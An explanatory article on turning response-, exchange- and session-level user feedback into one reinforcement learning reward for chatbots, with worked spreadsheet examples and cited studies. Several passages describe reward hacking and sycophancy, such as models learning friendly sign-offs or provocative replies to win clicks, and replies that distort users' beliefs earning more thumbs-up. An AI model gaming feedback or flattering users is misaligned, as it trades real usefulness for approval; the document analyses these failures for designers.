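# Combining feedback on replies, exchanges and whole sessions into one training score for a chatbot

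## What does it mean to train a chatbot on three levels of feedback?

A chatbot is a language model that answers a person's messages one after another. The model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, then learns to imitate good answers. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it tries out answers and a score determines which become more likely. Part of that score can come from users. They click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer or rephrase a question that got a bad answer, and some rate the whole conversation at the end or come back the next day.

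These traces come at three levels: the single reply, several turns together, and the whole session. But reinforcement learning needs one number for each reply, so the designers must decide how to turn the traces into that number. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a ChatGPT update that went wrong, explains that the choice of reward signals and their relative weights shapes how the model behaves at the end of training.

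### How reinforcement learning changes a chat model

The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible reply to a message. In the basic loop OpenAI describes, developers give the model a prompt, the model writes several replies, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated replies more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely.

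The mathematics of one update is short. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives it in a form that, slightly simplified, reads

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here x is the conversation so far, y is the reply, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to that reply. θ is the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The gradient term is the direction to change the parameters to make the reply more likely. Ψ is a single number for how good the reply was. The update makes the reply more likely if Ψ is positive, makes it less likely if Ψ is negative, and changes nothing if Ψ is zero. User feedback can influence this update only through Ψ.

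Ψ is calculated from the reward, the number that training is meant to increase. For a mathematics problem, a short program can compute the reward by checking the answer. Nobody can write such a program to check whether a reply was helpful, so developers use a reward model, a second model that learns to predict a judgment or a signal as a number. A reward model can also score the many replies that the policy writes during training and that no user has ever seen.

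*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how the developers trained two reward models. For helpfulness, they collected 66,000 pairs of replies. An earlier DeepSeek model, rather than users, compared each pair four times, with the order of the replies shuffled, and the developers kept only the pairs with a clear difference. A reward model that learns from such choices between two replies is called a preference model. For safety, they trained a separate reward model on 106,000 prompts with replies labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

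In the standard setup one prompt and one reply make up the entire episode, as Lambert explains: the reward belongs to the whole reply, and the reply has no influence on what the model sees next. A real conversation is different. A clarifying question earns nothing by itself and may pay off two turns later. To capture this, reinforcement learning uses the return, the sum of the rewards from a given turn to the end:

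$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count less. With γ = 0.9, a reward two turns away counts for 0.81 of its value. Lambert notes that virtually all implementations for language models set γ to 1, so they don't discount, because they score one finished reply. He expects that discounting may matter again where a model takes several steps, each with its own consequences.

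A reward or return alone is a poor guide to how well a reply did, because a score of 0.7 may be excellent for a hard question and mediocre for an easy one. The update therefore uses the advantage, which is how much better a reply did than a comparison level. In the textbook definition, that level is the return the policy would get on average from this point in the conversation. Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm behind many early chatbots, estimates this level with an additional network, typically about as large as the policy.

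*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy writes a group of replies to the same prompt, and the group supplies its own comparison level:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Normalisation subtracts the group's mean reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Suppose the policy writes four replies to one message, and two receive a reward of 1 and two receive 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the good replies get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. If only one of the four receives a 1, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. The successful reply then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and the others get about −0.58 each.

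Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives more weight to rare successes and rare failures. Lambert reports that Liu and colleagues proposed dropping the division because it favours prompts on which nearly all replies are right or nearly all are wrong. He has reservations about this proposal, because the model may have most to learn from a hard prompt with only one correct reply.

When all the replies in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the group provides no training signal. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this holds no matter how many of the replies were wrong. If user feedback is recorded as 0 for almost every reply, most groups will therefore provide no training signal.

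One more term usually enters the objective. The policy begins as a capable model, and a reward model is only reliable for replies that resemble those it learned from. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

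The term D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and it is zero when the two agree. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, leaving it less free to pursue reward. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04 with 64 replies per question, while *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 with 16 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Lambert observes that many developers of reasoning models now omit the penalty entirely. However, those models are often rewarded for answers that can be checked for correctness, unlike a chatbot scored on users' clicks.

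### The three levels

Response-level feedback, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, is about a single reply. Its advantage is that the user clicks on that reply directly, so there is no need to work out which reply the feedback refers to.

Multi-turn feedback shows only across an exchange, which is several consecutive turns on one matter. A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. A user who rephrases the same question or presses retry has probably not got what they wanted. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) formalizes this by treating each user message after the first as one that may contain feedback on the model's previous reply. Many messages contain none and only continue the conversation. A user can also reject a sound proposal, and *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) cautions that users' reactions depend on their context and are not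 labels of correctness.

Session-level feedback concerns a whole conversation. Where a session ends is partly a matter of convention. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Efficient User Satisfaction Prediction in Conversational Agents* (2020) defines a session as the turns that fall within a certain time window. The feedback may be a rating or something the user does later, such as returning the next day. *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) collected 1,042 ratings from users of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, who scored each session from 1 to 5 when it ended.

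The levels differ in how often they provide feedback during a conversation. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026), a paper on sales chatbots, separates dense rewards, given at every turn, from sparse rewards, given once per session. Its dense rewards come from fixed rules on repetition, length and tone rather than from the customer, so a score for every turn does not necessarily reflect the user's opinion of that turn.

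Training cannot keep the levels of feedback separate because they all affect the probability of the same replies. Suppose a user gives a reply a thumbs-up and then rates the session poorly. The thumbs-up is a reason to make the reply more likely and the rating is a reason to make it less likely, but its probability can only move one way. Running a separate update for each signal does not avoid the problem. Both updates follow the same gradient, so in the basic update rule their sum equals a single update using the sum of the two scores. Training therefore always gives the thumbs-up and the session rating relative weights, even if nobody chose them.

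The same need arises when GRPO compares whole conversations. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models in conversations with a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. Their environments gave a reward at each turn, but GRPO still needed one score per conversation to compare the conversations in a group. In its usual form, GRPO also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a reply the same advantage. If a reply contains a correct formula and a misleading explanation, training makes both more likely or both less likely.

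### A session about a spreadsheet

In a hypothetical session, a user wants a spreadsheet formula that adds up sales by region. In reply 1, the chatbot asks which columns hold the regions and the amounts, and the user answers. Reply 2 contains a formula that gives the wrong total, and the user objects. Reply 3 corrects the formula, and the user writes that it works. Reply 4 is a friendly sign-off. The user clicks thumbs-up on it, writes nothing more, and rates the session 4 out of 5, which is 0.75 when the 1–5 scale is converted to 0–1.

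| Reply | What it does | Thumb | User's next message | Session rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks a clarifying question | 0 | +1 | |
| 2 | Gives a wrong formula | 0 | −1 | |
| 3 | Solves the problem | 0 | +1 | |
| 4 | Signs off in a friendly way | 1 | 0 | |
| Whole session | | | | 0.75 |

Assigning even these few numbers takes judgment. A zero in the thumb column means the user clicked nothing, which is not the same as a neutral opinion. The zero beside reply 4 in the next column means no message followed. The +1 for reply 1 is debatable, because the user only answered a question. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* does not count ordinary next turns and follow-ups as feedback, so reply 1 would probably get a 0 under that scheme.

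The columns also use different scales. The thumb and the rescaled rating run from 0 to 1, but the next-message signal runs from −1 to +1, so adding them up gives the next message twice the range of the thumb by default. Group normalisation doesn't correct this, because it removes only the overall scale. Multiplying every combined score in a group by ten also multiplies the mean and standard deviation by ten, so the advantages stay the same, but the proportions between the signals inside each score don't change. One therefore has to choose those proportions before calculating a combined score for this session.

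Timing is another problem, because the rating arrives after reply 4 and does not belong to any particular reply. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) notes that a judgment of the whole conversation captures the overall experience but cannot identify which reply caused it. Copying 0.75 to all four replies would reward the wrong formula as much as the right one. Using the return does not solve this either, because with the next-message values as undiscounted rewards, the returns of the four replies are 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the later success cancels out the mistake in reply 2. Working out how much each reply contributed to a later result is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as conversations get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the subject, describes tasks of 10 to more than 100 turns in which one wrong step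 near the start causes dozens of correct later steps to receive the same penalty.

In the thumb column, the session's only click went to the sign-off, not to the reply that solved the user's problem. Thumbs, like the other signals, are proxies, measurable stand-ins for the usefulness that the designers want. The user may say that a formula works and discover next month that it skips new rows, or may give a good rating partly because the chatbot was polite. Lambert explains that developers accept proxies anyway because nobody can write down precisely what people want from a reply, so they use recorded preferences instead. In this session, training on thumbs alone would make cheerful goodbyes more likely without reinforcing the reply that contained the working formula. This is a small instance of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by means that do not serve the reward's purpose.

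## What does each level of feedback measure?

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, follow-up questions and return visits are all proxies for usefulness, but they arrive at different times, come from different users and can usually be interpreted in more than one way.

| Signal | When it arrives | Who leaves it | What else it can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumb or emoji | Seconds after the reply | The few users who stop to click | The reply was flattering |
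| Retry | Right after the reply | Users who still want an answer | The user wanted a second version to compare |
| Rephrasing or correction | With the next message | Users who carry on | The first request was unclear |
| Thanks | With the next message | Users who write again although they need nothing more | Politeness |
| Continuing | With the next message | Everyone who stays | The problem is still unsolved |
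| Session rating | At the end | Users who answer when asked | The last reply went well |
| Length or abandonment | At the end | Everyone, with no extra effort | A short session may be a quick success |
| Return visit | Days or weeks later | Everyone, with no extra effort | Habit, or a job that requires the tool |

### Thumbs and emoji

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records that a user liked or disliked one reply enough to click, and few users do. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analyzed nine weeks of logs from a programming assistant that Google's developers use internally. The 372 developers in the sample exchanged about 36,000 turns with it and clicked a thumb on about 200 of them, or 0.6%. Some apps also offer emoji, such as the "love" reaction that Meta has used in training, but users have to be willing to click those too.

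The users who click are also unusual. Most have had a very good or, far more often, a very bad experience, according to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026).

### The user's next message

Many users write a next message anyway, so using it as feedback on the previous reply takes them no extra effort. Nam and colleagues had a language model rate the sentiment of each message as a measure of that reply's quality. It labeled about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive, together about 13 times the number of turns with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Pasted error messages were at first misread as user anger, so the researchers separated them from the developer's own words and scored those words again. In a hand-checked sample, the final labels matched human judgment 75% of the time. Negative labels may outnumber positive ones because users have to write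 again to get a wrong answer corrected but can leave once they have a right one.

Judging messages by tone misses many calm corrections. A request to label a chart's y-axis is neutral in tone, but it shows that the chart was incomplete. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* therefore sorts messages by what the user does in them. Besides praise, it uses four negative categories: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and corrects it, or asks for missing information.

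The researchers labeled every user message after the first in about a hundred conversations from two public collections. LMSYS-chat-1M comes from a website where people compare models, and WildChat comes from people who shared their conversations in return for free access to GPT models. In the WildChat sample, 30 of 34 second messages and 85 of 86 messages from the fifth turn onward contained feedback. Praise was rare in both collections.

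Yet *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found signals of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in only 12.8% of WildChat's 148,715 multi-turn conversations. The other count used a small sample of 34 conversations, but the counting method matters too. People read each message for that count, whereas Shi's team used GPT-4 with a list of 18 criteria. Automatic detection can miss a lot of feedback. For example, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that people had marked as feedback when it repeated the hand-labeling in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*.

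Researchers disagree about whether some user messages count as positive feedback. In *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics*, Chugh, Mone and colleagues (2025) divide users' next messages into refinements, which try to repair a failed reply, and follow-ups, which they count as evidence that the user's goal was met. Their scheme gives a reply a positive score when the user asks a follow-up question, while a scheme that treats follow-ups as ordinary conversation would give it no credit.

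People reading the same conversation can also disagree. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog commentary on a study of ChatGPT conversations, cites agreement of only 0.13 between human annotators who judged the quality of an interaction. The measure, Cohen's kappa or a similar statistic, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Annotators who only had to decide whether a WildChat or LMSYS message contained feedback reached 0.70. One likely reason is that satisfaction, unlike a complaint, often does not show in the text.

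### Length, departures and return visits

Session-level signals other than ratings cover every user, because the system can log them automatically, but they are hard to interpret. In the Google logs, conversations with negative sentiment lasted about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive and 4 for neutral ones. A long session with a programming assistant is therefore often a sign of trouble, while a long session with a social chatbot may mean the user is enjoying the conversation.

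Abandonment is also ambiguous. About a third of the Google conversations contained only one user message. Some of those developers presumably got their answer and others gave up, but both cases look the same in the logs.

Return visits seem closer to what a company wants, since people tend to drop tools that don't help them. But they are only weakly linked to any particular conversation. Nam and colleagues compared each developer's average sentiment over four weeks with whether that developer used the assistant in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so sentiment accounted for about 2% of the variation in who came back. A developer may return because a colleague recommends the tool, or stay away because a project ended. The signal also arrives weeks after the replies that might have caused it, and the model may have changed by then.

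### Training on what users do next

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested what happens to a chatbot that pursues signals from users' behavior. They used 3.1 million messages that BlenderBot, a social chatbot from Meta, had sent to the public. They ignored explicit ratings and labeled each message good or bad by what the user did next. The simplest version counted a message as good if the user replied at all. Other versions required a reply of at least 20 words, at least 5 words, or at least 5 words with a tone that was joyful, positive or merely not negative.

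The researchers trained a classifier for each version to predict the label. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the classifier picked the one it scored highest. Selecting replies this way favors the same kinds of reply as reinforcement learning would. Crowdworkers compared the selected replies with ordinary BlenderBot replies, and a language model checked 200 replies per version for undesirable behavior.

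| What counted as a good reply | Wins minus losses against ordinary BlenderBot (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot | | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User wrote 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| 5 words or more, not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| 5 words or more, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting for any user reply made the chatbot more controversial and no better liked. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have provoked users into answering once more. The 20-word version won the most comparisons, even though a user's long message can also be an angry one. It produced only 7 more unfriendly replies out of 200, which could be chance. The first version's increase in controversial replies, from 34 to 49, is less likely to be chance. Adding tone to the label reduced both problems, but the "not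 negative" version raised the share of replies that asked for information from 32.5% to 60%, and some of that information was off-topic.

The researchers also tried to predict how many more words or turns the user would contribute to the conversation. Accuracy stayed below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, and they dropped the idea. A single reply is a poor predictor of how long a session will last, which limits what a model can learn about that reply from session length.

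### Using what a complaint contains

The labels in the BlenderBot experiment mark a reply as bad without indicating what a better one would contain. A complaint often does. *WildFeedback* turns complaints into pairs for preference training in four steps:

1. GPT-4 finds a user message that expresses dissatisfaction, for instance a request for something more precise and less elementary.
2. The conversation up to the criticized reply becomes the prompt, and the criticized reply becomes the rejected half of the pair.
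3. GPT-4 summarizes what the user seems to prefer.
4. GPT-4 writes a new reply with that summary as an instruction, and this becomes the preferred half.

The main version of the dataset has 20,281 pairs of replies. In each pair, the user rejected one reply. GPT-4 wrote the other, which is labelled as preferred, but the user never saw it, so it is a guess at what would have pleased them. In a second version, the model being trained writes both replies.

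Shi and colleagues trained three small open models on the pairs. Phi 3, from Microsoft, rose from 15.4% to 32.4% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of technical questions. But the same model reached 30.5% after training on pairs that GPT-4 had written and ranked without any user feedback, so most of the gain came from GPT-4's writing. The users' contribution is clearer on test questions drawn from other complaints, where a LLaMA 3 model trained on *WildFeedback* beat its counterpart in 45.5% of comparisons and lost in 38.8%. When GPT-4, which judged the comparisons, could also see the users' stated preferences, the model won 50.8% and lost 38.0%.

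*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* isolates the value of the complaint more directly. For each criticized reply, GPT-4o-mini wrote two kinds of replacement, one from the user's original message alone and one after also reading the failed reply and the complaint. The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate 20,000 replacements of one kind or the other. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written for the benchmark, and on 500 longer, more complex requests from real users in WildBench.

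| Model, trained on WildChat | MT-Bench, complaint unseen | MT-Bench, complaint used | WildBench, complaint unseen | WildBench, complaint used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Using the complaint raised scores on the short questions and lowered them on the long ones. Vicuna's WildBench score even fell below the 26.0 it had before training. With LMSYS data, Vicuna gained a little on MT-Bench and Mistral gained nothing, while both again did worse on WildBench.

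The researchers offer two possible explanations. Targeted corrections may help only with easier tasks. Alternatively, WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, and a model that has learned to infer unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. Another of their results fits the second explanation. A reward model compared the two kinds of replacement for LMSYS conversations. It preferred the version informed by the complaint in 19% of cases when it was given only the original message, and in 48% when it was also given the complaint. The informed reply answers a request that the user had not yet fully made, so training on it teaches the model to add things that the prompt does not mention. Those additions may be good guesses when a question is short and vague, but they depart from what a detailed request asks for.

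The simpler approach of encouraging praised replies and discouraging criticized ones did not do reliably better. With LMSYS data, it left Vicuna's MT-Bench score unchanged at 6.09 and lowered its WildBench score to 21.33.

*WildReward* (2026) records the strength of users' reactions as well as their direction. It grades them from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction) and leaves out ambiguous ones. Its reward model learns to predict the probability of each grade and outputs the expected value. If the probabilities of grades 1 to 4 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the score is 2.9. The model is trained with ordinal regression, which assumes that the grades have an order but not that the steps between them are equal. However, the expected value does treat the steps as equal, so moving a user from rejection to mild criticism counts as much as moving one from mild approval to explicit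 satisfaction.

### How well can a judge recover what a user felt?

All these methods, as well as training on simulated reactions, need a model that reads a conversation and estimates the user's reaction. The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* compares such estimates with the users' own scores. Its 115 Chinese-speaking participants planned trips, meals, gifts or courses of study with an assistant. After each conversation they scored every reply from 1 to 5. The 8,060 scores average 4.23, and about 16% are 3 or lower, which the benchmark counts as dissatisfaction.

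The main tests used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as the judge. With general instructions on what makes a good reply, its scores correlated with the users' own at 0.13 to 0.21. The correlation rose to 0.36 when the researchers gave it a summary of how the same user had scored replies in other tasks, including what separated a 3 from a 4, and adjusted its scores to that user's usual range.

Detecting dissatisfied users was harder. The usual measure is F1, which combines the share of unsatisfactory replies that the judge finds with the share of the replies it flags that really are unsatisfactory. The general judges scored between 0.17 and 0.30, and the personalized one scored 0.37. Calling every reply unsatisfactory would score about 0.27 at the collection's overall rate of dissatisfaction.

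Much of the improvement probably reflects users' scoring habits. Copying the score that the same user had given to the most similar earlier reply reached a correlation of 0.33. Knowing that someone is a generous rater helps predict their scores, but it does not help in choosing between two replies to that person during training, because the generosity raises both scores. A stronger judge, GPT-5.4-mini, reached 0.42 on a subset of 20 users, where Qwen3-8B reached 0.34. Users scored the replies after the conversation was over, so a good or bad ending may have affected the scores they gave to earlier replies.

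### Why a session label hides the decisive reply

Suppose a user would score the four replies in one session 5, 5, 1 and 5, and the four in another session 4, 4, 4 and 4. If the session rating follows the average, both sessions receive a 4, even though only the first contains a failure that the developers should fix. If the rating instead follows the worst or last reply, the sessions get different ratings, but the developers still have to find the reply responsible.

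Averaging ratings over thousands of sessions isolates the effect of one type of reply only if everything else in those sessions varies at random, but replies do not appear at random. Friendly sign-offs mostly occur after the chatbot has solved the problem, so they go together with high ratings however many sessions are logged. A reward model trained on those logs could learn to treat sign-offs as a cause of satisfaction. Clarifying questions could be linked to low ratings in the same way if they occur mostly with difficult requests.

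### Noise and bias

Feedback can contain both noise and bias. Noise is random error, such as a thumb clicked by accident or a rating swayed by the user's mood. It raises the score as often as it lowers it, and its effect on an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Bias shifts the score in one direction, so collecting more data makes the average more precise but doesn't correct the error.

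The thumbs show how large a bias can be. Let q be the share of replies that satisfy the user, r₊ the probability that a satisfied user clicks thumbs-up, and r₋ the probability that a dissatisfied one clicks thumbs-down. The share of thumbs that point up is then

$$\frac{q\, r_+}{q\, r_+ + (1-q)\, r_-}$$

If 80% of replies satisfy users, and 1% of satisfied users click thumbs up while 10% of dissatisfied users click thumbs down, only 29% of the ratings will be thumbs up. Increasing the number of ratings from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error from about 4.5 percentage points to about 0.45, but the estimate stays near 29% instead of approaching 80%.

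Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed system whose feedback implied a quality of 34% before correction and 83% after. The 83% is an estimate that depends on the method's assumptions. Their method sorts conversations into topics and weights each topic by its share of all conversations, not of the feedback. It also needs outside knowledge about how often users click. Without that knowledge, the problem has no unique solution, because the logs provide only two numbers for three unknowns. In the example above, 0.8% of all replies get a thumbs-up and 2% a thumbs-down. A system that satisfies only half its users would produce the same log if 1.6% of the satisfied users and 4% of the dissatisfied users clicked.

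In tests with simulated feedback that treated GPT-4's scores as the true quality, the corrected estimate was off by 4 to 13 percentage points, while the plain average was off by 25 to 43. Versions of the method without good prior knowledge of click rates were off by 22 to 33 points.

For training, misjudging the overall level of satisfaction matters less than misranking replies, because reinforcement learning compares replies to the same prompt. If click rates were the same for every reply, the more satisfying reply would still get the better score on average. The ranking fails when the replies affect who clicks. Suppose reply A satisfies 80% of users, and 1% of those satisfied users click thumbs-up. Reply B satisfies only 60%, but its charm leads 3% of them to click thumbs-up. For both replies, 1% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. Over 10,000 uses each, A collects 80 thumbs-up and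 20 thumbs-down, while B collects 180 and 40. Training on the difference, which is 60 for A and 140 for B, would favor B.

Real feedback contains biases of this kind. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude and flagged those that could distort a user's beliefs or values or take over their decisions, for example by confirming a delusion. The flagged conversations received more thumbs-up than the baseline. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that, in the LMSYS conversations, prompts whose replies got positive feedback were of lower quality than randomly chosen prompts. Many came from users who were trying to get past the model's safety rules and praised it when it complied.

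## How can several scores be combined into one?

Developers can combine signals at four points in training: the label that a reward model learns to predict, the reward, the advantage, or the choice of replies to train on.

The earliest place to combine the feedback is in the labels used to train the reward model. For example, a rule might count a reply as good if the user did not object to it and later rated the session 4 or higher. In the spreadsheet session, this makes replies 1, 3 and 4 good and reply 2 bad. A single reward model learns to predict the label, so its output is already the combined score. The chatbot company Chai has trained on a joint label. But developers who want to change the rule have to relabel the data and retrain the reward model.

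Developers who have a separate reward model for each signal can combine the models' scores into a single reward, as Meta did with a weighted mix. They can then change the weights by editing a formula. They can also combine the signals one step later, by normalising each one separately and adding up the resulting advantages.

Finally, one signal can select the replies and another can score them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, describes an earlier method that generates extra replies to each problem and filters them by length and by reward per token. A chatbot developer could similarly keep only sessions rated 4 or higher and score the replies in them by the user's next message. But the model would then learn nothing from the sessions that users disliked, whereas giving the replies in them low scores would make the model less likely to produce such replies.

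*FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026), a paper on speech generation, tried choosing one reward at random for each prompt. On average this amounts to a weighted sum of the separate advantages, but each group of outputs trains the model toward a different goal. The scores oscillated early in training. They rose faster and more steadily with a weighted combination, so the researchers used that method instead.

### A weighted sum

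The simplest rule multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results:

$$r = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), an overview of training methods, lists the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 as an example. Its developers combined answer checks, a learned reward model and a length reward with an explicit weight.

In the spreadsheet session, weights of 0.5 for thumbs, 0.3 for next messages and 0.2 for the session rating, which every reply receives, give these scores:

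| Reply | 0.5 × thumb | 0.3 × next message | 0.2 × session rating | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clarifying question | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 2. Wrong formula | 0 | −0.30 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| 3. Working formula | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 4. Friendly sign-off | 0.50 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The sign-off (reply 4) scores higher than the reply that solved the problem (reply 3). Changing the weight of the session rating cannot fix this, because the rating adds the same amount to all four replies. Reply 3 scores higher than reply 4 only if next messages get more weight than thumbs ratings.

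A method that normalises over a whole batch would reinforce the sign-off most. GRPO compares alternative replies to the same message, so it would not compare replies 3 and 4 with each other. But a warm sign-off that attracts a click would score 0.5 higher than a plain one, and a working formula would score 0.6 higher than a broken one. If each group split evenly between the better and the worse version, normalisation would turn both gaps into advantages of +1 and −1, and training would reinforce warmth as strongly as correctness.

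A weighted sum also lets a high score on one signal make up for a low score on another. If the user had clicked thumbs-up on the wrong formula because the explanation was friendly, reply 2 would have scored 0.35 despite the objection. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) criticizes plain sums for this reason. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which studies training on lists of criteria, traces a collapse in training to a related weakness. Each criterion earned a fixed share of the reward regardless of difficulty, so the policy could satisfy the easy criteria and neglect the one that mattered. The researchers instead group related criteria and give a group's full weight only when all of them are met.

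### A gate

With a gate, one signal can override all the others:

$$r = \begin{cases} -p & \text{if the reply breaks a rule} \\ \sum_k w_k\, r_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here p is a fixed penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses a gate that sets the score to zero if a reply fails one essential criterion, only partly meets two essential criteria, or contains a fault such as a repetition loop.

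Setting the score to zero is safe only where scores cannot be negative. In the spreadsheet session it would raise the wrong formula from −0.15 to 0. A rule from *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) avoids this:

$$\bar r = r - v\,\max(r, 0)$$

v is 1 if a detector finds a known way of cheating the reward and 0 otherwise. A violation cancels a positive score but leaves a negative score unchanged. The model earns nothing extra for avoiding violations, so the detectors do not give it a new score to exploit.

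A gate can also control a single signal. Liu and colleagues let an easy reward count only if a more important one reaches a threshold. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to computer programs, rewarding speed only if the program passes every test. In the spreadsheet session, the rule might count a thumb only if the user's next message is positive. The sign-off's score then falls to 0.15, and the working formula's score stays at 0.45. However, this rule would also discard a thumbs-up for a correct final answer if the user left without writing again.

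A gate can prioritize one reward over another when adjusting their weights fails to do so. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. It is easier to keep an answer short than to get it right, and in similar runs with a smaller model, accuracy dropped early while the model learned to be brief. Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the share of overlong replies clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25.

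The researchers then rewarded brevity only in correct replies. With their own normalisation method, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong replies rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

### A constraint

A constraint raises one score while keeping another above a floor:

$$\max_\pi\; J_1(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_2(\pi) \ge b$$

Developers can train the policy to raise its average on one score while keeping its average on another at or above a floor. For example, they might raise session ratings while keeping the average next-message score at 0.2 or more. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets such a floor for every secondary goal.

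The usual way to train with a constraint is to turn it into a weighted sum whose weight adjusts itself:

$$\mathcal{L} = J_1 + \lambda\,(J_2 - b), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(b - J_2)\big)$$

The weight λ is called a Lagrange multiplier, and η sets how fast it changes. λ grows while the protected score is below its floor and shrinks once the score is above it. With a floor of 0.2, a current average of 0.1 and η = 0.5, λ rises by 0.05 at each update. Developers choose an acceptable level for the score instead of a weight, and that choice may be easier to justify.

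*Safe RLHF* (2023) applied this to a chat model. One model scored helpfulness and another scored harm, and the multiplier followed a moving average of the harm scores. The paper put a ceiling on harm, which is the same constraint with the sign reversed. The ceiling applies to the average over all replies, as the formula in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) shows. A policy can therefore satisfy it with many harmless replies and a few very harmful ones, whereas a gate acts on each reply.

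### When one signal drowns out another

Weights give the intended proportions only if the signals vary by similar amounts. Suppose turn rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, session rewards have one of 1.0, and the two are uncorrelated. Their sum has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + 1.0^2} \approx 1.005$$

After normalisation, a reply one standard deviation above average on the turn signal gains 0.1/1.005, or about 0.10. A reply one standard deviation above average on the session signal gains about 1.0. The turn signal therefore has a tenth of the session signal's influence, although both have a weight of 1.

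In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove that if signals are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the GRPO advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the sum. They trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one score for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score varied more. In one example, a Llama model stopped using Japanese and returned simplified English, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. GPT-4o-mini preferred this model's translations to those of the untrained model only 35.6% of the time. When the researchers normalised the two scores separately, this rose to 68.8%.

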